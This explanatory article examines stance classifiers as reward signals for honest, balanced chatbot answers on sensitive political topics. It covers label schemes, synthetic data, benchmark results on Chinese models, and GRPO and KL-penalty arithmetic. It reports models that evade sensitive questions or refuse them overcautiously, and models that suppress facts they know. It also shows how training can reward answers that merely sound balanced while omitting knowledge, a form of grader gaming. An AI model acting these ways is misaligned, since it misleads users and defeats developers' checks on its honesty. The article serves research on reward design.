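# Stance Classifiers as Reward Signals for Honesty on Sensitive Topics

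## What is a stance classifier, and why use one to reward honesty?

A stance classifier is a small model that labels the stance of a text. In chatbot training, the text is an answer to a politically or socially sensitive question, and the label records whether the answer sets the matter out fairly, takes a side, dodges or declines. Some developers want models that answer such questions without dodging or taking sides. One way to get such a model is to turn the classifier's output into a score and train the model to raise that score.

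Consider the question "What happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989?" and four invented answers to it.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "Chinese troops fired on protesters and bystanders while clearing the streets around Tiananmen Square. The government put the dead at between 200 and 300. Other estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand, and there has been no independent count." | Balanced |
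| "The army put an end to a dangerous riot, and its firmness gave China the decades of stability and growth that followed." | Slanted |
| "Beijing changed a great deal in the 1980s. The square at its centre is among the largest in the world and draws millions of visitors." | Evasive |
| "I can't discuss this topic. Is there something else I can help with?" | Refusing |

The balanced answer states the shooting as a fact, because the evidence for it is overwhelming, and gives conflicting figures only for the death toll, which is disputed. An answer that presented "soldiers killed protesters" and "nobody died" as equally good accounts would be false balance, and a good classifier should not label it balanced. The slanted answer responds to the question, but it gives a verdict instead of describing what happened. The evasive answer contains no false statements, but it also has no information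 about that night. A refusal also withholds information the model could give, so strictly it is a form of evasion, but a separate label is useful because refusals are much easier to spot.

Projects define these labels differently. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a small classifier that sorts politicians' answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, with no label for slant. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two language models judge chatbot answers and are instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it presents both sides but attributes every view to other people. If the answer says in its own voice that both sides have merit, it counts as taking a position. One grader could therefore label a careful survey of the arguments about abortion "balanced" while another labels it "refusing". When these labels are used as a reward,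 their definitions determine much of what the trained model will do.

### Models, classifiers and rewards

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, one piece at a time. Because it usually draws at random from a range of likely pieces, it can answer the same question differently each time.

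A classifier takes a text and returns a number for each label on a fixed list, say 0.90 for balanced, 0.06 for slanted, 0.03 for evasive and 0.01 for refusing. It learns from labelled examples, which a language model can be instructed to write in the case of a stance classifier.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. A grader, meaning any model that scores answers, gives each one a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times without showing the policy a correct answer. When the grader is a stance classifier, the simplest reward is its score for "balanced", though working reward formulas add other terms.

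Rewards of this general sort helped make chatbots evasive. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used reward models learned from people's preferences, a different kind of grader from a stance classifier. Its researchers' impression, from working with the models rather than from a count, was that shifting the emphasis between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce models that were "extremely avoidant when sensitive topics come up", or models that almost always engaged. One of their models, asked who the most beautiful person is, replied that it had no criteria for deciding. Since rewards can affect how much a model avoids a subject, it is reasonable to hope that a different reward can teach it to stop.

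### Honesty, accuracy, neutrality and directness

"Honest" has a broad meaning in this field, and using a stance classifier as a reward tends to merge four qualities, even though a response can have one without the others. Honesty is saying what one believes, without leading the listener to believe something else. Accuracy is saying what is true. Neutrality is favouring no side in a dispute, and directness is answering the question asked.

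Suppose a model answers the Beijing question, "Troops cleared the streets around the square, and the government reported between 200 and 300 deaths." The answer is accurate and direct, but it is not neutral, because it gives only one party's figure. Whether it is honest depends on facts about the model that are not in the text. The answer misleads by omission if the model has learned the higher estimates and would normally mention them, but it is honest if the official figure is the only one the model has learned.

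"Belief" is a loose term for a language model, but a workable definition is what the model tends to say, across many phrasings, when nothing in its training or instructions discourages it. This definition has some empirical support. Several Chinese open-weight models will deny an event in one answer and describe it correctly in another, which is good evidence that their training taught them to suppress information they have.

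Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence defines neutrality more exactly in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), as "maximum equal approval." An answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Approval is measured by surveying both sides. Suppose 85% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one draft answer, 60% of each side approve of a second, and 30% of each side approve of a third. The second draft is the neutral one, because approval of the first is unequal and fewer people approve of the third.

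Stray reaches this definition by ruling out simpler ones. Accuracy is not enough, because a speaker can deceive using only true facts. The goal also can't be an AI that never changes anyone's mind. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several chatbots moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away, but this would give the model an incentive to hide information or lie whenever a good argument would persuade someone. Stray therefore does not consider the shift towards Biden evidence of bias by itself, since it matters whether good arguments or omissions produced it.

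The definition works less well when the facts are not in real dispute. Approval from both sides doesn't show that an answer is true, and a side that denies the Beijing shooting might withhold its approval from any answer that states it plainly. Stray grants that the procedure will not always give an ideal result and offers it as a default for cases where more specific knowledge is lacking. That seems right, and it means accuracy has to come first where such knowledge exists. Stray's measure also requires surveying people. A classifier trained on machine-written examples uses no survey data, so its "balanced" label is at best a guess at how a survey would turn out.

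The easiest way to seem neutral is to say very little, so a reward for neutrality also needs to reward directness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which used a prompted language model as the judge, multiplied the score for lack of bias by a score for helpfulness, so an unhelpful answer received no reward even if its wording was even-handed.

### How often models give balanced answers

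On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark called "Training on the Party Line". It consists of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including the Tiananmen protests, the status of Taiwan, Xinjiang, human rights and internet censorship. The company recorded whether each answer gave a balanced explanation, repeated the official position, sidestepped the question or refused. According to a Czech news report, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41% of the time. The figure was 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, and 92% for Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. Jarvis AI says only that the labels came from Aleph Alpha's evaluation system, so it is unclear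 whether a small classifier or a large judge model produced them.

Models can fail to earn the "balanced" label in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the sensitive questions. Jarvis AI considers this easier on the user than a long answer full of stock political phrases, since the user can at least see that the model won't discuss the subject. The failure of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was harder to catch. Asked about censorship in the United States, it began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

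Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, and it competes with the Chinese models it tested. On 3 October, five days after the benchmark appeared, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that the company was presenting its own language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a reason to compare them with other people's.

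Other tests support the general picture but complicate the details. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories and used Claude to judge the answers. Its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that on politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, even when the question was about Estonia or Australia. CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language, and no blinded human panel checked the scores.

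*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI, reports a more favourable case. Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation. This does not contradict Aleph Alpha, since the GLM models come from Zhipu, which is not among the three developers that Jarvis AI lists. This exchange was in English, and the language of the question also matters. In the CEIAS test, GLM-5, an earlier model of the same family, failed on 8% of answers to the ten most sensitive topics in English but on 62% in Mandarin.

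Western models' answers also change with the language of the question. Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who asked several models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The answer in Chinese showed China's leadership and institutions in a better light in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus, 84% for the older GPT-4o and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. These figures compare two answers from the same model, so they don't show whether either answer was balanced.

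Chinese regulation probably explains much of the pattern. According to CEIAS, a provider must submit a set of 2,000 test questions before launching a public service, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within state-approved limits. A reward designed to meet that standard would use the same technique as one designed for honesty, but its labels would favor the refusals and slanted answers that a stance classifier is supposed to mark down.

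### Why a small model does the grading

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge because a script can compare the model's final number with an answer key or run its code against tests. The Beijing question has no answer key, since thousands of different wordings would deserve the "balanced" label. An answer could also contain every expected date and figure and still be slanted by its last sentence, as Qwen's answer on American censorship was.

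People can judge such things, but slowly, and reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of answers. At one minute per answer, scoring a million takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A larger team would finish sooner, but the policy keeps changing as it trains, so labels for last week's answers are of limited use for this week's.

A large language model can do the judging instead, as it does in several of the projects above, but it takes more computation. The computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a judge with a hundred times as many parameters needs about a hundred times as much computation for the same text. The judge also has to process its written instructions along with every answer.

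*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a system that answers contested questions from documents it looks up. A classifier with 355 million parameters first sorts those documents into supporting, opposing and neutral. The classifier runs on the team's own machines and makes no calls to a larger model. A larger commercial model, gpt-5-mini, labels the finished answers, but only during offline evaluation. On topics that were not in its training data, the small classifier correctly identified the stance of 588 planted documents 90.5% of the time. This shows that a model of this size can identify stance on unfamiliar subjects. It does not predict how well a stance classifier would work as a reward, because sorting documents for and against a proposition is a different task from deciding whether a chatbot has dodged a question.

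The saving is not always large enough to justify using a small classifier. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used a prompted judge in the training loop, so a team with a modest number of training questions and enough money can skip the classifier. A classifier becomes more worthwhile as the number of answers grows.

Using a stance classifier to reward honesty rests on the hope that models withhold what they know mainly by dodging questions and slanting answers, so that penalising both will bring the knowledge out. But stance graders usually don't check whether an answer is true. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tells its judges that they are not assessing correctness, and the CEIAS scoring likewise ignored whether a model had its facts about a country right. This is sensible for measuring stance, but it makes the scores riskier to use as a reward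 for honesty.

A stance classifier has access to the text of an answer but not to what the model knows. Training can therefore raise the score by teaching the model to sound open and balanced, even if the answer leaves out what the model would say if unconstrained.

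## How is such a classifier trained on synthetic examples, and how accurate is it?

To build a stance classifier, a developer chooses the labels, has a language model write answers for each one, filters out the bad answers, trains a small model on the rest, sets a threshold for what counts as a positive, and tests the result on topics that weren't in the training data. Researchers have published data and error counts for two related tasks, sorting politicians' replies by how evasive they are and sorting documents by the side they take. A classifier for chatbot answers would have the problems of both.

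### Choosing the labels

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition in which teams built systems to label answers from interviews with American presidents. Each answer has one of nine evasion labels, and each evasion label belongs to one of three broader clarity labels.

| Clarity label | Evasion label | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Reply | Explicit | States the requested information |
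| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the information without stating it |
| Ambivalent | General | Stays too vague to settle the question |
| Ambivalent | Partial/half-answer | Covers only part of the question |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the subject, then moves off it |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question |
| Clear Non-Reply | Declining to answer | Refuses openly |
| Clear Non-Reply | Claims ignorance | Says the speaker does not know |
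| Clear Non-Reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means |

These labels suit politicians' answers better than chatbots' answers. "I don't know" gets the same clarity label as a refusal, though it may be the honest answer for a language model. A direct but one-sided answer also counts as a Clear Reply.

Interviewers often ask several questions at once, and CLARITY splits these into parts and labels the answer once for each part. If a president fully answers one of three questions, the same answer can therefore be labeled clear once and evasive twice. *PolERo* (2026), which describes a similar collection in Romanian, reports that 67.4% of CLARITY's items come from split questions, and that these are labeled Ambivalent far more often than single questions are. The Romanian project dropped multi-part questions. Chatbot users often ask them, so a developer has to decide whether an answer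 that skips one part is evasive.

### Writing and filtering the examples

Once the labels are settled, the developer instructs a language model to write answers that fit them. For the Beijing question, an instruction might be "Write something that sounds informative but never mentions the shooting", and the developer adds the resulting answer to the training data with the label "evasive". Because the label comes from the instruction, no one has to label the answers by hand, but the label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction.

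*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* used synthetic examples because two of the three classes had too few real ones. CLARITY's training set has 2,040 ambivalent answers but only 1,052 clear replies and 356 clear non-replies, and early versions of the Duluth classifier handled the non-replies badly. The team had Gemini 3 extract typical phrasings from the two rarer classes, such as "I cannot comment on ongoing diplomatic discussions", and combine them with random political contexts. This added 2,672 examples and brought every class up to 2,040. For a second version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made small edits to real answers by swapping, inserting and deleting words, which added 1,086 examples. The team read 50 random examples to check their quality.

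Fifty is a small number, and *Factual Yet One-Sided* reports a more careful check of its 588 machine-written documents, each meant to argue for one side using true claims. Two people read 252 of them. After reviewing the doubtful cases and settling their disagreements, they judged that all 252 took the intended side and that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim.

A check like this catches wrong labels but not a lack of variety. The machine-written documents ran from 45 to 82 words, while comparable human-written ones ran up to 361, although the median was 66 words in both groups. That project used the uniform documents for testing, but a classifier trained only on such text would see a narrow range of what a chatbot can produce.

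### Training a small model and testing it on new topics

The small model is usually an encoder, a language model that processes a whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers instead of generating more text. The developer adds a final layer that converts those numbers into one score per label. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's existing parameters until the correct label tends to get the highest score.

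The 355-million-parameter classifier in *Factual Yet One-Sided* started from RoBERTa-large, an encoder already trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Classifying whether a document supports a position, opposes it or stays neutral is a similar task, so the model needed relatively few new examples. It was trained on 1,898 documents (738 for, 740 against and 420 neutral) and one paraphrase of each, in five passes through the data.

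The classifier processed at most 256 tokens (word pieces), or about 200 English words. Many chatbot answers are longer, so a classifier with this limit could miss a slanted ending like the one in Qwen's answer about American censorship. A developer would need to use a higher limit or score answers in sections.

To test the classifier on new topics, the researchers divided their 42 into six groups of seven. They trained six versions, each on five groups, and tested each on the group left out. They kept every paraphrase in the same group as its original. Without these precautions, a classifier could do well by memorising which phrases go with which side of a familiar debate, but that would help little when users raise a new one.

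The result was a macro-F1 of 0.889. This measure combines two others. Precision is the share of the texts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the texts deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them for one label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, about 67% of the answers in CLARITY's 308-item test set are Ambivalent. A program that always printed "Ambivalent" would have that accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.27 because it would score zero on the other two labels.

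*Factual Yet One-Sided* reports F1 scores of 0.973 for neutral documents, 0.856 for supporting ones and 0.848 for opposing ones. The neutral score may overstate the classifier's accuracy, since the neutral documents came from Wikipedia and the others from a collection of debate arguments, which differ in style as well as stance. Most errors confused supporting and opposing documents. For example, two documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, with phrases like "Expert consensus condemns the alternative", and the classifier labelled both as opposed to the machines. A chatbot can also favour one side by dwelling on the faults of the other.

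Since this classifier labels documents and nobody used it as a reward, its 0.889 is no guide to accuracy on chatbot answers.

### How well systems detected evasion

CLARITY is closer to this task because its systems judge answers to questions. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that, in the final standings on the three clarity labels, the best of 41 submissions reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 and the median was 0.72. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports that the organisers' baseline scored 0.82, so more than half of the submissions did worse than the baseline.

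The nine evasion labels were much harder to predict. The baseline scored 0.57, and Tran Tan and Dinh Thien came eighth of 33 with 0.56. The scoring was lenient. Three annotators labelled each test item separately (*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026), and a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of their labels (*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026).

The average doesn't show how much accuracy differs between open and disguised evasion. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's best system was a large prompted model, Grok-4-Fast, rather than a small classifier. On the 308-item test set, it had an F1 of 0.82 for claims of ignorance and 0.72 for open refusals, but only about 0.30 for dodging and for deflection. It found 19% of the dodges. It also labelled 42% of the implicit answers as explicit, apparently because it treated staying on topic as answering directly. Used as a reward signal,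 a grader that catches refusals but misses dodges would penalise the evasion that users can already see and leave the rest unpenalised.

Synthetic examples helped, but it is hard to say how much. The Duluth classifier, an encoder with 184 million parameters, scored 0.69 on the competition's 237 evaluation items when trained on real data alone. Adding answers edited by Claude raised the score to 0.74, and adding new answers written by Gemini raised it to 0.76. On the 308-item test set, the Gemini examples raised the score only from 0.64 to 0.66. A larger Duluth model for the nine evasion labels fell from 0.45 in development to 0.28 in the final evaluation, which the team attributes to differences between the two sets of answers. Both sets came from presidential interviews, so scores could fall further when a classifier trained on such interviews is applied to chatbot answers.

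*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) tested several small encoders, but its best clarity results came from a large language model given 27 worked examples in its prompt.

### When annotators disagree

A classifier can't be much more accurate than the labels used to test it. In *PolERo*, an expert labelled 85 answers independently, and the project's three annotators matched the expert 94 to 95% of the time on the clarity labels and 85 to 89% of the time on the evasion labels. Raw agreement percentages like these can make labels look more reliable than they are.

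Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, had two experts label 200 social media posts. The labels covered attitudes to Europe and to Russia, and for each subject a post could be pro, anti, neutral or not relevant, which makes eight yes-or-no decisions per post. The experts agreed on 84.6% of these decisions before they discussed their differences. Yet the average Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.324. Kappa is

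κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each applied the label at their usual rate but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck.

The two figures differ because most labels don't apply to most posts. Suppose two experts each mark 26 of the 200 posts "anti-Europe", but only 11 posts are marked by both. Another 159 are marked by neither, so the experts agree on 170 of 200, or 85%. Two people who each marked 13% of posts at random would agree about 77% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.34, close to the Moldovan average. In this invented example, the experts disagree on 30 of the 41 posts that at least one of them marked "anti-Europe".

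The accuracy of the classifier, a prompted large model, followed the same pattern. Its F1 was 0.810 when Piras and colleagues pooled all the decisions, but its macro-F1 was 0.620. It was best at identifying posts that had nothing to do with Russia (0.932) or Europe (0.885). It scored 0.750 for anti-Europe posts and 0.700 for anti-Russia posts, so the remaining four labels must have averaged about 0.42.

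The rare labels are likely to be the ones that matter for a stance classifier. An agreement rate of 85% on "slanted" means little unless the developer also reports kappa, or at least how often the annotators used the label.

### Thresholds and rare evasions

The rarity of evasive answers also causes trouble when the developer sets a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as evasive. Suppose that at a given threshold the classifier flags 90% of evasive answers (90% sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other answers unflagged (90% specificity). Suppose also that it scores 1,000 answers, of which 10% are evasive.

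- Of the 100 evasive answers, it flags 90.
- Of the 900 other answers, it wrongly flags 90.

The Duluth classifier was wrong nearly half the times it labeled an answer a clear non-reply. It applied the label to 32 of the 308 test answers, and 15 of those were mistakes. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of the answers that were not clear non-replies, but those answers far outnumbered the 23 that were.

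The problem grows if training works. Once only 2% of the policy's answers are evasive, the same classifier flags 18 evasive answers and 98 others in every 1,000, so about five in six of its flags are mistakes. A higher threshold would remove some of these mistakes but miss more evasions. The priority is to improve specificity. At 99% specificity, with a tenth of answers evasive, only 9 of the 99 flags would be wrong.

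Balanced training data can hide all this. Gemini's examples made each class a third of the Duluth training set, whereas non-replies were about 10% of the original data. A classifier trained on equal classes will tend to overestimate the chance that an answer belongs to a class that is rare in practice. The developer should therefore set the threshold using answers sampled from the policy, and recheck it as the policy changes.

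### Questions can carry a slant too

The pipeline also needs questions to prompt the synthetic answers and to test the finished model, and their wording matters a good deal. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of producing them. One inserted a topic into a fixed sentence such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" The other had Claude Opus 4.8 write complete questions, using real users' questions as examples. Both sets covered six subjects and included questions meant to be neutral.

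GPT-5.4 mini answered the questions, and a panel of three large models, again not a small classifier, scored the answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. Answers to the neutral template questions were 0.48 points from neutral on average, compared with 0.07 for the fully synthetic questions. When the user asked for information about climate change, the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points on the template questions and 0.39 on the synthetic ones.

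The likely cause is the topic wording inserted into the templates. To fit every template, the climate topic became "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently treated as implying that the problem was serious. The effect varied by topic, with climate change and the war in Ukraine accounting for 85% of the difference between the two methods on neutral questions. But a developer who used such questions could mistake a slant in the question for one in the model.

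The synthetic questions are the better choice, since human annotators found them about as realistic as real ones. The 0.07 still needs careful reading because, as Chalkidis points out, the judges' neutral category includes answers that set out both sides and answers that decline to commit. The judges count only outright refusals separately. A model could therefore score near zero by being either balanced or vague, which a stance classifier is supposed to distinguish.

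### Who decides what counts as slanted?

In a synthetic pipeline, whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as slanted, whereas Stray would survey the two sides. If the instruction writers ask only for "a slanted answer about Taiwan", the rest depends on the tendencies of the model that generates the examples.

Using several models does not remove the difficulty, because a majority vote produces a label but can't show that the label is right. Chalkidis chose judges from China, Europe and the United States, hoping their leanings would differ. The judges agreed least about Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two.

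A censor could swap the labels "balanced" and "slanted" and use the same method to reward propaganda. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue more generally that the methods developers use to make models behave as intended work equally well for any purpose, and that improving them also improves the tools of censors. For instance, more precise classifiers are better at filtering out forbidden answers.

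China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

In an experiment reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. These results show that a model's refusals can follow quite specific political boundaries.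 Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused this pattern, since the models also differ in training data and design.

The best reply is that censors already have what they need. They have lists of prompts to refuse, output filters and the power to ban foreign models, so keeping honesty classifiers secret would hinder them less than it would hinder everyone else. Ball and Hackemann themselves want alignment research to continue. They also want tests that can detect suppressed information without a developer's cooperation, and a good evasion classifier is a natural part of such a test.

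This reply works well against crude censorship but less well against subtle censorship. Refusals are the most visible sign of censorship, and a classifier that penalised them while rewarding the official line would make the censorship harder for users to notice. Publishing the labels, the instructions and a sample of the examples would at least let outsiders see which answers a developer called slanted, but it would not restrain a government that preferred to keep them secret.

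### Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

Choosing the classifier with the highest test score as the reward can be a mistake, as Scott and Roberts (2026) found in *KARMA* with a different kind of grader. They trained a reward model with about one billion parameters to predict whether a comment on the discussion site Reddit would be well received, then used its score to train other language models. Unlike a stance classifier, this model was fitted to people's votes.

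One version of the classifier used only the text of the conversation and had an F1 of 0.717. The other also used the name of the forum and the time of posting, and had an F1 of 0.752. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful comment scores above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, was also higher (0.772 against 0.750).

The reward that predicted votes more accurately gave worse training results for at least one of the two models Scott and Roberts tried. With the text-only reward, Falcon 1B became less toxic and agreed less with users' stated views. With the more accurate reward, it became worse on both measures than before training. Results for Pythia 1B were mixed, as the more accurate reward did worse on humour and stereotypes but better on toxicity and agreement. Scott and Roberts attribute the harm to the reward's reliance on forum and time, which help to predict votes but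 carry little information about how to write a good reply.

Two small models are limited evidence, but a later study of a different grader supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models with four billion parameters as judges and found that the judge most accurate on a fixed test is not necessarily the best one to train against. Accuracy was still useful. Policies trained with a judge that had been trained for the task reached higher peak quality than policies trained with an off-the-shelf judge.

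In KARMA, even with the text-only reward, all six models that Scott and Roberts trained using ordinary chat data became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the models had probably not just forgotten the facts. Scott and Roberts could not have foreseen the drop in truthfulness from F1 or AUC, which measured only how well the reward model predicted votes.

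## How does the classifier's score change the model during reinforcement learning?

In the most widely used kind of training, the classifier's score for an answer matters only relative to the scores of other answers sampled for the same question. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the group's average. Over thousands of training steps, small differences in score can determine how the model usually answers.

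### One training step

A common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath paper and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the Beijing question, and the stance classifier gives them "balanced" scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Each answer then gets an advantage:

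advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.46 | 25% | 35% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.37 | 25% | 27% |
| C | 0.3 | −0.73 | 25% | 20% |
| D | 0.2 | −1.10 | 25% | 18% |

The last two columns describe a toy policy that can give only these four answers. They follow an update rule from a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), with an unrealistically large step to make the effect visible.

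A real language model doesn't store a separate probability for each answer, so GRPO applies the whole answer's advantage to every word piece in it. If answer A ends with a slanted sentence that the classifier missed, the update makes that sentence more likely along with the accurate ones before it. The same parameters also produce the answers to other questions, so those change too. GRPO uses clipping, which removes the benefit of moving a word piece's probability past a set limit in one update. This slows the policy's change, but the policy can still change a lot over many updates.

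Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. Suppose that late in training the four scores are 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The advantages are now 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of 0.02, which is probably noise in the classifier, affects the policy about as strongly as the earlier difference of 0.7 did. Such groups become more common as the policy learns to score well, because its answers become more alike. The advantages are all zero only when the scores are identical, in which case the group provides no training signal.

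### The KL penalty and what training converges to

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started as. The objective is then

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, notes that GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training loss instead of subtracting it from each answer's reward.

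The objective has an exact solution. Suppose training shifts a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The expected reward changes in proportion to reward(A) − reward(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between the two answers' log ratios. At the best policy no such shift helps, so the two changes must be equal. Rearranging gives

odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β)

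Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so two answers that were equally likely end up at 95% and 5%.

| β | Odds multiplier for a gap of 0.1 | Odds multiplier for a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 403 |

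The multiplier is the same whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or a mistake by the classifier. Suppose a starting model refuses the Beijing question 70% of the time, gives a balanced answer 20% of the time and dodges smoothly the other 10%. The classifier scores refusals at 0.1, balanced answers at 0.9 and dodges at 0.8, which is already too high for dodges. With β at 0.1, the solution has 84% balanced answers, 16% dodges and almost no refusals. If only the score for dodges changes, from 0.8 to 1.0, dodges become 58% of the answers. Refusals almost disappear in both cases, so a developer who counted only refusals would miss the increase in dodges.

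This kind of mistake is realistic, since the graders in the last section were much better at catching refusals than dodges. Using a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no reward could make it worse. Two answers that the classifier scores at 0.49 and 0.51 would then differ by a full point of reward, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

Real runs usually stop well before they reach the solution, and a neural network can't adjust every answer independently, so these figures show the direction of the pressure but don't forecast the result. They understate the pressure in one respect, because GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, that is never above 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. A nominal β of 0.1 therefore behaves like 0.05 or less.

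Some developers leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a system for solving mathematics problems that was trained without the penalty so that the model would explore more. This is reasonable when a script can check the final answer. When the reward comes from a stance classifier, however, dropping the penalty removes the only term in the objective that favours the starting model's behaviour. The optimal policy then gives only the highest-scoring answers, however odd they are.

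### Adding and multiplying scores

A developer who wants answers to be both balanced and helpful needs to combine a score for each, plus another if the reward also covers how well the model states its confidence. Whether the developer averages or multiplies these scores affects which flawed answers still get a high reward.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
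| Unusable output | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Helpful answer with some slant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Weaker answer with more slant | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The unusable output might be a string of empty phrases, which takes no side and so gets a perfect balance score. Averaging its scores gives it half the maximum score and ranks it above the third answer, which at least tells the user something. Multiplying them gives it zero, which is why *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* multiplied its scores.

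Multiplying the helpfulness and balance scores has drawbacks. If a model starts by refusing everything and scores zero on both, becoming more helpful doesn't raise its reward until its balance score also rises. Classifier mistakes also distort the reward more than they would with averaging. Suppose an answer deserves 0.9 on both scores, but the classifier wrongly gives it 0.3 for balance. Its average falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a loss of a third, while its product falls from 0.81 to 0.27, a loss of two thirds. Multiplying still seems the better default for sensitive questions, because empty answers are easy to produce, but it needs a classifier that rarely gives good answers low scores.

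Neither method guarantees that both qualities improve. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) examines training runs on combined rewards in which some objectives improved while others got worse. Its explanation, which it calls a covariance law, is roughly that an objective improves when the combined training signal tends to strongly reinforce answers that score well on that objective. If the most balanced answers in each group are the least helpful, and helpfulness dominates the combined score, balance will fall even though the reward includes it. The paper proposes adjusting the weights during training so that each objective keeps a positive covariance with the signal.

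### Overoptimisation

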